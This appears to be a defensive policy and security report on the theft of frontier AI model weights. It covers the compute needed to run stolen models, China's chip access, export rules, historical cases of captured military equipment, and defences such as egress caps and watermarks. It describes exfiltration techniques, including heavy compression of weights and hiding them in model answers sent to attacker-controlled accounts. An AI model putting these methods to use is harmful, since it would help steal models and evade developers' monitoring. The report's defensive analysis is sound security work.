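A national chat service has shorter conversations and many more of them. Suppose 100 million people use it each day and each receives 5,000 tokens, including the model's intermediate reasoning. That averages 5.8 million tokens a second, or perhaps 11.6 million at busy times. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that a server with eight H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, produced about 14,800 tokens a second with a somewhat smaller model. If each server produced a more cautious 10,000, the service would need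 1,160 servers to write its answers at busy times. DeepSeek's figures imply that reading users' input took about 40 percent of its servers, so the total would be roughly 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips.

Agents for a whole economy would be far more demanding. At 80 chips per thousand, ten million of them would need 800,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* gives a rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. An H200 is rated at 700 watts.

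| Use | H200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 8 | 11 kilowatts |
| 1,000 agents, weights shared | 80 | 110 kilowatts |
| 1,000 agents, separate servers | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| Chat service for 100 million people a day | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10 million agents | 800,000 | 1.1 gigawatts |

Eleven kilowatts is about what a home charger for an electric car draws. A model three times as large would need at least three times as many chips to serve one user, and shorter conversations would reduce the number of chips needed to run the agents. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the smallest and largest uses differ by a factor of 100,000.

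### How much computing power China has

Most worry about theft is about China, so its stock of chips is a good test of whether a major state could use a stolen model widely. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic.

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese organisations had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 900,000 came from Chinese-made chips, about a million from chips rented in foreign data centres, and roughly 450,000 each from legal imports and smuggled chips. A colleague who estimated from demand for chips rather than supply reached nearly the same total.

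The figures for smuggling are especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at 290,000 to 1.6 million by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces smuggling routes through Chinese universities and traders in Southeast Asia.

The total has probably grown since. In October, the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) reported on a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put China's access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and projected 8.8 million in 2027. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would be American-designed chips.

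Chinese factories cannot quickly replace Nvidia's chips. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power. The paper projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

Even so, one site would be enough for the chat service. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, five times what the chat service needs, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times the capacity of the Huawei site.

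Counting chips in H100-equivalents also understates how well China could run a stolen model, because the unit measures arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. By April 2025 Chinese buyers had acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to satisfy export limits. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. The H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 2.8 million agents at 80 chips per thousand agents. Based on their memory, which is 96 GB per chip, they could hold about 12 million.

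Those chips are already in use. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users. A stolen model would have to displace existing services or research, although little would be lost if it replaced a weaker model on the same chips. Power is less of a constraint. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, and ten million agents would use about a twentieth of it.

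### The American rule on rented chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

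Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of either chip.

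Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large customer among linked buildings. Those that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

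An allowance of 760 chips is generous for someone who only wants to run a stolen model, since it would support more than 9,000 of the agents in the example. The rule will limit a national service or a large research programme much more. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, and a thief may rent through a company that appears to have no connection with China.

American policy has moved in more than one direction. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply foreign branches of Chinese companies. The November rule also deleted an export classification for model weights, which came from a 2025 rule that the government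 had decided not to enforce. The deletion makes little difference to theft, which would bypass export licensing anyway.

Chips appear to have become harder to get. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs $2.8 million on the black market, and that Nvidia's overseas partners face a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers. These changes came before the rule took effect, so it is too early to say how much the rule will add to the difficulty.

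### A criminal group, a rival company and a state

RAND sorts attackers by their resources. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, lists up to $1 million and about ten experienced people for a leading criminal group. An ordinary operation by a state's hackers might have $10 million and 100 people, and a top-priority one could have $1 billion and 1,000 people. These budgets are for the theft itself, but they suggest roughly what each attacker could spend afterwards.

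At $3 per chip per hour, $1 million would rent an eight-chip server for almost five years. A criminal group that could steal a frontier model could therefore afford to run it, contrary to the common assumption that only states have the hardware. It could also pay with stolen cards or hijack somebody's cloud account, as the criminals behind LLMjacking do. But renting puts the stolen file on a machine owned by a company that keeps records and has a legal department. The group would probably also lack engineers experienced with large models, and might need one or two months to get good results.

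A rival AI company could put stolen weights to use fastest. It already runs models of similar size, so its engineers could have the stolen one working within days or weeks. Selling access openly would be risky, since the developer it was stolen from could recognise the model's style and mistakes. Using the model for internal research or as a teacher for distillation would be safer, though anyone who worked with it could reveal the theft.

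A major state can order companies to supply chips and engineers, but coordination takes time. Officials would have to decide who may know about the theft and which projects should give up computing power. They might also worry that the developer had planted a faulty model as a trap. A small intelligence unit could start using the model within a month, while wide use across government might take three to six months.

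| Thief | What it could run | Likely set-up time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | One or a few servers | 1 to 2 months | Skilled staff, and hiding on rented machines |
| Rival AI company | Thousands of agents or more | Days to 1 month | Using the model without exposure |
| Major state | A national service | 1 month for a small unit, 3 to 6 for wide use | Coordination, and chips at the largest scale |

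Chip controls therefore limit the state's most ambitious uses of stolen weights but do little to stop a small group from hacking with the model. They offer almost no help to a defender who worries mainly about hacking.

### Calculating the time saved

If a thief copies a model on the day the developer finishes it, the time it saves equals its lag behind the developer minus its set-up time. A thief that is eight months behind and needs one month to set up saves seven months, while one that is four months behind and needs two months to set up saves two.

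A protection that added a month to the set-up would reduce the time the thief saved from seven months to six in the first example, and halve it in the second. A later theft also saves less time. If the thief in the first example waited three months before copying the model, five months of the lag would remain, and the theft would save four.

Suppose the developer finishes a new model every four months and the thief copies each one immediately. If the thief would otherwise lag by eight months and needs one month to set up each model, it runs each model seven months sooner than it could without theft. Repeated theft keeps the thief seven months ahead of where it would have been for as long as the thefts continue. The gains from three thefts in a year don't add up to 21 months, because they apply to different models.

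When the thefts stop, the thief's advantage lasts only until its own research catches up with the last stolen model, assuming it kept that research going. A company that had come to rely on theft could end up further behind than it started.

If the stolen model also speeds up AI research, the extra gain depends on the size of the speed-up and the length of the head start. If the model lets the thief's researchers work 50 percent faster, they do 10.5 months' worth of research during a seven-month head start, 3.5 months more than they would have done without it. With a two-month head start, the extra is one month. If the model speeds them up by only 10 percent, the extra is less than a month even with a seven-month head start.

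A shortage of chips hurts the thief more when the stolen model is used for research. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and agents that run on the thief's chips leave fewer for experiments. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. A Chinese laboratory might therefore speed up its research less with a stolen model than the model's owner does, and the owner is using the same model to move further ahead.

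### The AI 2027 security forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Romeo Dean's supplement forecasts how well the companies would protect their weights and when someone would steal them.

Dean assumed that Chinese developers would stay about six months behind American companies' best internal models. China would start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, then steal OpenBrain's most advanced model in early 2027. The American government would find out within a month and help OpenBrain improve its security, but protection against the most capable states would take about another year.

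Some of these numbers come from polls of security professionals at workshops. The respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, although people who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than most. Dean assumed that about 0.5 percent of the thousand or so employees with access to important secrets were already spies, roughly the rate in the Manhattan Project.

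Dean also expected research secrets to be much harder to protect than weights, because a thief needs only a few pages of text. The forecast compares one kilobyte of secrets a month with two terabytes of weights and gives the difference as around a million times. The figures differ by a factor of two billion, which strengthens the point.

With a six-month lag and one month to set up, the theft in the forecast would save China five months. In the scenario the stolen model also speeds up research considerably, so those months are worth more than they would be today.

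Nobody can judge the main forecast yet, because the predicted date of the theft has not arrived. Dean's assumption about the lag has held up well. The Institute for Progress estimated the lag at about 6.5 months in October 2026, though it compared released models and Dean was forecasting the lag behind models not yet released. Dean was also right that Chinese companies would keep publishing strong models.

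The merger of Chinese companies does not seem to have happened. In September 2026 American agencies accused six separate companies of distillation, and several of them were still releasing competing models. This matters for the forecast because Dean expected the merger to give China a head start on security.

Dean expected American companies to begin protecting their weights against leading criminal groups and insiders during 2026. No public assessment shows whether they have done so. The top ten priorities that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 still included hardware that keeps weights secret while a model runs and a tamper-proof module for storing them. Less than a year before the forecast theft, experts evidently thought both needed a lot more work.

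## Which protections delayed the copying of captured equipment

Armed forces have tried five kinds of protection against losing secret equipment to an enemy. They can keep a device where the enemy cannot pick it up, destroy it before the enemy gets there, design it to be of little use without a secret kept somewhere else, or control the materials and machines needed to copy it. Once they know of a loss, they can also change their own systems so that the captured device is less useful to the enemy.

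Wartime records sometimes show almost to the day how long a captor took to copy a device. It is harder to judge how much of that time was due to a protection, because a captor short of engineers or factories might have been slow anyway.

### Keeping the proximity fuze out of reach

An anti-aircraft shell rarely hits an aircraft directly, so it has to burst close by. Early in the Second World War, gunners had to predict the right moment and set a timer before firing. When Germany began bombing British cities in 1940, shooting down one aircraft took an estimated 20,000 rounds. A radio proximity fuze needs no preset timer. It contains a tiny transmitter, senses the signal reflected from the target and sets off the shell when the reflection is strong enough. In a trial described by NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the cruiser USS Cleveland destroyed three remote-controlled drones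 with five shells.

The US Navy first shot down an enemy aircraft with the proximity fuze on 5 January 1943, south of Guadalcanal. Shells that failed to explode at sea sank, but an enemy could dig up those that fell on land. Kevin Allen writes in Warfare History Network that American air commanders feared the enemy would copy the fuze and use it against Allied aircraft. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, therefore banned its use anywhere the enemy could recover and study it. Gunners defending England could use it against German flying bombs in the summer of 1944, but artillery on the Continent could not use it until December.

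The ban kept the fuze off European battlefields for 23 months after its first success in combat. The 23 months are well documented, but how long the ban delayed a German copy is an inference. By December 1944 the war in Europe had less than five months left, too little time to go from a captured specimen to mass production. A specimen recovered in early 1943 would have given German engineers two years. They might still have failed, because their electronics industry was already overstretched and they would have needed to mass-produce a radio that could survive being fired from a gun.

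The ban probably did more to keep an enemy from building a countermeasure than from copying the fuze. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo* reports that an engineer named Salisbury took two weeks to build a jammer that set off the fuzes about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, kept the jammer even more secret than the fuze because he feared the military would refuse to use a weapon so easily defeated. Salisbury was on the same side as the fuze's designers, so an enemy would have needed longer to build a jammer, but probably much less time than to copy the fuze.

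The chiefs' ban, meant to keep the proximity fuze secret, left Allied armies without it in Italy and for most of the French campaign. The fuze may make a shell 5 to 10 times as lethal as one with a timer or a contact fuze. It is unknown how many soldiers would have lived if the chiefs had lifted the ban a year earlier.

### The magnetron that survived a crash

Britain had a similar dilemma over the cavity magnetron, which produces powerful radio waves about 10 centimetres long. Waves this short let a small aerial form a narrow beam, so a bomber could carry a radar, called H2S, that mapped the ground at night or through cloud. The main part of a magnetron is a solid copper block with cavities cut into it. An explosive charge could wreck the electronics around the block and still leave enough of it for an enemy to measure.

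At first the British authorities refused to let the magnetron fly over enemy territory. According to *German Multi-Cavity Magnetrons* (Ciardiello, 2018), around the end of 1941 they approved a substitute that used an older device, the klystron. Losing the substitute would have shown Germany only what Britain could do in early 1940. Then an aircraft crash during comparison tests killed the substitute's design team. On 15 July 1942 the authorities cancelled the substitute and cleared the magnetron for use over Europe.

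Britain kept the magnetron out of German hands for three years, but that protection ended soon after bombers began using it in their H2S radar. They first used H2S on the night of 30 January 1943, and three nights later German defences shot down a Stirling bomber carrying a magnetron near Rotterdam.

German engineers decided to build exact copies so that British and German parts would be interchangeable. The committee in charge first met 20 days after the crash. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) reconstructs the engineers' progress from the committee's minutes.

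| Date | Progress | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 1943 | Engineers compare a German power magnetron with a captured one | 6 weeks |
| 19 May 1943 | Four copied magnetrons delivered | 3½ months |
| 22 June 1943 | A radar built mostly from salvaged British parts on trial | 4½ months |
| 2 September 1943 | Six copies of the radar allocated | 7 months |
| About 1 July 1944 | Some 35 sets of a German redesign, Berlin A, delivered | 17 months |

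Bauer infers from the comparison in March that Telefunken had already made and tested a complete copy of the magnetron. The deliveries in May are firmer evidence, so three and a half months is the safer estimate of how long the copying took.

The early radar copies were poor. A test flight reported in July 1943 achieved a range of 6 kilometres, when the committee had expected at least 20. By October another copy had a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, and nobody was sure why it performed so much better than the others. Copying the shape of the magnetron tubes took weeks, but making them well was still difficult two years later. *LMS10 versus CV64*, a commentary on British tests of German magnetrons made near the end of the war, describes considerable machining faults and signs of trouble sealing the tubes.

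It is doubtful that the years of secrecy achieved anything. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Bernard Lovell, who had worked on H2S, recalls a dinner in the 1970s with Hackenberg, a German astronomer who had worked at Telefunken and collected the pieces of the Stirling. Hackenberg said that the Germans already knew about the magnetron but had orders from Hitler to disregard it and carry on with existing equipment. In his report from February 1943, Hackenberg had called the British device a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell then traced the Russian papers and found that a laboratory in Leningrad had built a comparable magnetron in the 1930s.

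British engineers had turned a laboratory device into a sealed tube that an aircraft could carry. Germany learned from the wreck how they had done it and, perhaps more importantly, that it was worth doing, much as DeepMind learned the value of large language models from OpenAI's papers. If Hackenberg was right, Germany might have continued to ignore the magnetron for some time even without British secrecy.

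In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Lovell also estimated that the secrecy delayed British equipment by six months. The delay made little difference to Bomber Command, which had other navigation aids, but Coastal Command could have used the new radar against submarines. Lovell thought the delay led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. He called this figure "just calculation", and it holds only if German submarines would have been just as slow to notice the new wavelength half a year earlier.

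### Destroying what the enemy might recover

On 2 May 2011, a Black Hawk helicopter modified to be harder to detect came down at Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. CBS News' *Stealth helicopter revealed by bin Laden raid* reports that the American commandos blew up as much of it as they could but had to leave the tail section intact. *Pakistan Returns Secret U.S. Helicopter Wreckage* (Martinez and Ferran, 2011) reports that Pakistan held the wreckage for about three weeks before returning it.

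In August the Financial Times and The New York Times, both quoted by the blog emptywheel, reported that Pakistan might have let Chinese engineers see the stealth Black Hawk first. A Financial Times source said the engineers took photographs and samples of the skin. The New York Times reported more cautiously that American agencies thought a visit was likely. Pakistan denied it, according to DW's *'stealth' technology* (2011). The Aviationist's *Pakistan let China examine Stealth Black Hawk helicopter* (2011) considered the story too predictable for the front page.

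We can't measure a delay here, because we don't know whether China saw the wreckage or what it could have done with the information. The explosives probably kept Pakistan and any visitors from getting working electronics. They did much less to protect the shape of the tail or the material of the skin, since an engineer can measure a surviving section and analyse a small sample.

The crew of an American EP-3E, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, had more time. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with the aircraft about 70 nautical miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control and landed on Hainan 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew stayed on board for about another 26 minutes. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) quotes a critic who thought Osborn should have tried for Vietnam,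 about 180 miles away. Osborn considered that a less attractive option because the aircraft had lost altitude and important instruments.

In a classified review, the U.S. Navy and NSA concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive. But the crew had little training in emergency destruction and no suitable tools for destroying computers. They were also preparing in quick succession to bail out, ditch in the sea and land. An earlier public report found no fault with the crew and recommended practice drills, according to CBS News.

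The most sensitive items left on board were two portable computers. One could process 40 kinds of signal that radars and weapons use to exchange data. The other, a laptop, held analysis software and its source code, which the crew did not need for the mission. When testers repeated what the crew had done to the first computer, the hard drive in the test was unharmed. Yet the drives from both computers came back from China shattered. The reviewers concluded that Chinese engineers had copied the contents and then broken the drives.

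Destruction therefore seems not to have delayed access to the software on these two computers. The review attributed this partly to procedures from a time when the equipment itself was the secret. Smashing a computer's case may make the machine unusable, but a captor who can still read the drive gets everything on it.

### Cipher machines and their keys

The same aircraft carried 16 cipher machines that the crew did not destroy, and the review rated the damage from losing them as low. The machines' designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture one.

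A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a key, which is a string of numbers that operators usually change every day. A captor who takes the machine apart can learn how it scrambles messages but still needs the day's key to read them. The machines on the EP-3E used keys of 128 binary digits, so there were about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. This protection fails if the design has a mathematical weakness that lets an enemy find the key without trying every possibility, or if somebody gives the enemy the keys.

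Erasing a key is also much easier than destroying a machine. The EP-3E's crew cleared the keys from every machine in their care and threw an estimated 95 percent of the sensitive printed keys and codebooks out of the plane. They tore up the rest by hand, which was less effective, since American experts pieced together tape torn the same way.

The value of keeping keys separate is clearest in the case of USS Pueblo, where the separation broke down. North Korea seized the ship, an American intelligence vessel, on 23 January 1968. The crew had 20 to 40 minutes to destroy what they could. They lit fires in two or three waste bins, which filled the rooms with smoke, and threw only one bag overboard, into water about 62 metres deep. They attacked the intercept equipment with axes and sledgehammers, but the blows bent the front panels, which jammed the equipment in its racks and left many of the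 parts behind the panels intact.

The NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment* estimates that the USS Pueblo's crew made only about 5 percent of the intercept equipment unusable and that North Korea captured 50 to 80 percent of the classified documents. North Korea also captured manuals and spare parts, and learned more by interrogating the crew.

The cipher machines aboard Pueblo included a receiver for the Navy's coded broadcasts to its fleet. Without current keys, the captors could have read very few messages, however closely they studied the machines. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had started selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967, including keys for Navy cipher machines. The machines from Pueblo made those keys much more useful to Soviet specialists.

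The Navy knew of the Pueblo's capture at once and sent new keys to ships around the world. This would have been a good response if the machines had been the only loss, but Walker and an accomplice, Jerry Whitworth, kept passing new keys to the Soviet Union. The United States did not uncover the ring until 1985, 17 years after North Korea seized the ship. There is no public information on how long Soviet specialists took to read a first message with one of the captured machines.

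Hornet's missing software may have held Russian engineers back in a similar way. But a drone needs its software until it crashes, whereas operators can erase a cipher machine's key when capture seems likely and load a new one later to use the machine again.

### Controlling what a copier needs

A shortage of cobalt also made extra work for the German engineers copying the magnetron, but did not stop them. Strong permanent magnets needed cobalt, which German industry could hardly get. The engineers fitted some of the first radar copies with magnets salvaged from crashed Allied aircraft, and designed the Berlin A radar to use an electromagnet instead.

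Losing a factory did more damage. In July 1943 the Sanitas Works, a company that mainly made X-ray equipment, was producing 10 copied magnetrons a week. Around the beginning of September, bombing destroyed the part of the company that made them. Telefunken took over production but could make at most five a month, nearly 90 percent fewer than Sanitas had made. The supply was still extremely poor in late February 1944.

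Germany had a working copy of the captured magnetron within four months but never used it on the scale it wanted. Bauer estimates that Germany built 500 Berlin radars and had perhaps 100 in operation at the end of the war. Ciardiello puts total production of the copied magnetron at under a thousand. The fall in output is well recorded. Bombing was one cause, but engineers and test equipment were also scarce, and other military projects competed for the same factories.

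China's decades of work on jet engines are the most extreme case of delay, though both inexperience and scarce inputs held China back. Controls on inputs fail when somebody sells the missing item, as happened with the milling machines used to make Soviet submarine propellers.

### Changing systems after a loss

After the EP-3E landed, the NSA replaced all the communications keys at risk within 15 hours. Replacing the worldwide key for GPS's military signals took 11 days because about 250,000 users needed a new one. Nobody had ever replaced it worldwide before. The US Space Command was able to do it that quickly partly because it had already sent users the next keys, a precaution learned from recent operations in Europe.

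New keys protect only messages sent after the change. If China had recorded American communications from 31 March and 1 April and reassembled the torn keys, it could still have read those messages later. The NSA checked what the affected networks had sent and found mostly short-lived tactical reports, but this was luck, because the two days fell on a weekend.

Changing a radar was harder. German engineers copied H2S and also built Naxos, a receiver that detected the radar's signals and showed where they came from. The German navy had five sets by May 1943, probably on trial. In October, a Naxos set on a Telefunken tower detected the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away. British officers argued about how to respond until 22 July 1944, more than 17 months after the crash near Rotterdam, when their signals staff recommended that bombers keep H2S switched off until they were within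 40 miles of enemy territory.

Moving to a new wavelength protected the Allies only briefly. Around January 1944, German forces recovered an American 3-centimetre radar from a crashed aircraft near Meddo in the Netherlands. By 5 April they had two Naxos radar detectors that covered both the old and new wavelengths.

The time a captor can exploit a loss is roughly the time the owner takes to discover it plus the time the owner takes to respond:

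$$\text{exposure} = T_{\text{discover}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

The United States knew almost immediately that the EP-3E's keys were compromised, so a fast response limited the exposure to 15 hours for most of them. Walker's spying went undetected for about 17 years, so the exposure would have been almost the same even if the NSA could have replaced every key within an hour of discovering it. The Navy changed its keys constantly during those years, but some of the people who received the new keys sold them.

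Late discovery also means that people who wrongly believe their messages are secure keep sending important ones. Patching depends on discovery too. Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue only after learning about it. The same problem can arise even when no equipment is lost. The German navy had no reason to give its submarine crews a new warning receiver until it realised that British aircraft had changed wavelength.

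### Ranking the protections

I rank keeping a separate secret first because it can make a captured machine almost useless for as long as the secret holds, with little burden on the people using it. Controlling inputs comes second. It rarely prevents a first copy, but it can delay use at scale for years. Keeping a device out of reach reliably delayed capture, but it meant not using the device where it might have helped most. Changing systems can be extremely fast, but I rank it below these because it does nothing about an undetected loss.

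| Rank | Protection | Delay or exposure | How firm the figure is | Might the captor have been slow anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate secret | Potentially unlimited, but ended by Walker's sales | Inferred from how the ciphers work | Unlikely, since the machines worked and the captors wanted to read the messages |
| 2 | Control of inputs | Decades for jet engines; magnetron output down nearly 90 percent for months | Output measured, share due to inputs inferred | Yes, for lack of experience and staff |
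| 3 | Out of reach | 23 months for the fuze in Europe; about 3 years for the magnetron | Time without capture measured, delay to a copy inferred | Probably, especially for the magnetron |
| 4 | Changing systems | Exposure of 15 hours for most EP-3E keys, about 17 years for Walker's | Measured | Does not affect the owner's response time |
| 5 | Destruction | No clear delay for the magnetron or the EP-3E's main computers; unknown at Abbottabad | Magnetron copied in a measured 3½ months, effect of destruction inferred | Possibly at Abbottabad |

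Destruction may deserve to rank higher than last. A crew that destroys everything leaves the enemy nothing to copy and leaves little to describe in a damage review, so the best-known cases are mostly failures.

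## Which protections would delay the theft and use of weights

The best protection for a captured cipher machine was a key kept separately, because a captor without the current key could read almost nothing. Developers can encrypt stored weights too, but they have to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who copies the decrypted file needs no key to use it. Most protection for weights therefore has to work before the thief has a complete copy.

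The five kinds of protection that armed forces have tried apply to weights as follows:

| Protection | What it means for weights | Delays the theft? | Delays the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | Few copies, few people with access, and caps on how fast data can leave | Yes | No |
| Separate secret | Encryption, with the key available only to trusted hardware | Yes, for a readable copy | Yes, if the thief gets only the encrypted file |
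| Control of inputs | Restrictions on chips | No | Little for a small group, months for the largest uses |
| Destruction | Deleting copies that nobody needs | Slightly, by leaving fewer to steal | No |
| Changing systems | New keys, passwords and servers after a break-in | Only if the theft is unfinished, or for the next one | No, once a plain copy is out |

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example fills 1,000 GB, or 8,000 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, copying it out takes about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. If the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, the transfer takes about 6 days at that same limit.

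The thief in the earlier example is eight months behind and needs a month to set up, so copying a new model instantly would save seven months. The thief would save about four months if the copying took 93 days, and almost seven if it took 6 days.

Slower copying also gives the developer more time to notice the theft. With a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, a developer would catch 61 percent of thefts that took 93 days but only 6 percent of those that took 6 days. If the daily chance were 0.1 percent, the developer would catch 9 percent of the 93-day thefts.

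Text needs very little bandwidth, so a single server's bandwidth can be strictly capped. The eight-chip server in the earlier example generates about 10,000 tokens a second, which is roughly 45 kilobytes of text, or 0.36 megabits. A cap of 1 megabit per second would not slow it down.

A large service is harder to protect. The example chat service for 100 million people needs 1,160 such servers to generate its answers at busy times. An intruder who controlled all of them could send a different part of the file from each and finish in about two hours. A single cap for the whole site would have to allow about 420 megabits per second of text, enough to move the file in just over five hours. A developer with many customers therefore has to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

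In 2024, some of the experts RAND interviewed considered these caps extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others thought they would not work and would do severe harm. Both groups may have been right about different systems. A cluster that only stores weights or runs experiments can have a very low cap because it has no customers, but a busy public service cannot.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists the bandwidth controls first among ten notable protections for weights but does not give the bandwidth limit.

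### How far a thief could compress the weights

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how much a thief could shrink a model before sending it out. They assume that the attacker has broken into a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the compressed weights in the model's ordinary answers to accounts the attacker controls.

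They estimate the number of days this would take as

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ the fraction left after compression, $E$ the bits each user receives per day, $N$ the number of accounts the attacker controls, and $s$ the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. The attacker controls up to 200,000 of 100 million daily users and can use up to a tenth of the output. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

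| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day to the output helps a thief more than compressing the weights 32-fold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest running the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate images and sound, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold its weights.

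The estimates are rough because the formula assumes that the risk of detection stays the same however active the attacker is. It also ignores the computing needed to compress the file on the developer's servers, which the developer might notice.

Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs fast, but a thief can accept a slow and damaged file, then rebuild the model and repair it with some extra training. In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues compressed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what its developer had used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects where random guessing scores about 25 percent, the model's score fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

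The figures work out at 14-fold compression, though the paper calls it sixteenfold with no loss of performance. The test score also understates the damage. When predicting ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original did. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights did much worse, with its MMLU score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent after 11-fold compression and a shorter repair.

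The paper also raises the possibility of 160-fold compression for a model with 70 billion weights, based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. Nobody tested whether the restored model still worked well.

The sixteenfold compression here is also measured against two bytes per weight. The 1,000 GB file in the egress example has only one byte per weight, so reducing it to one bit per weight would shrink it eightfold. Copying it at 1 megabit per second would then take 12 days, rather than the 6 days that sixteenfold compression would allow. If the developer's lead is short, a thief who damages the model by compressing it may end up with something no better than the best open-weight model.

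Brown and colleagues tried three defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress, which raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent.
- They rearranged the weights at intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. They then found a cheap way around this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
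- They added a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when the developer made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

They consider the watermark the most promising because it takes few resources and is fairly robust. A developer who finds a stolen model can use the watermark to learn which server the model came from and close that route before the next model is ready. The watermark does not delay the theft or use of the stolen model.

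### Checking the model's answers

If a thief has to hide the weights in the model's answers, the developer can check those answers against what the model should have produced. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this and how much it would slow a thief down. One of them works at Anthropic.

A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Another computer with the same weights, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. The developer records the prompt, seed and answer for every request, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the requests. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and those tokens will not match the rerun.

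Even answers that nobody has tampered with don't always match the checker's, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, this left about 2 percent of tokens with more than one plausible choice. The checker has to accept any of the plausible tokens, so an intruder can still send one bit of hidden data by choosing between two acceptable tokens, but can send nothing where only one is acceptable.

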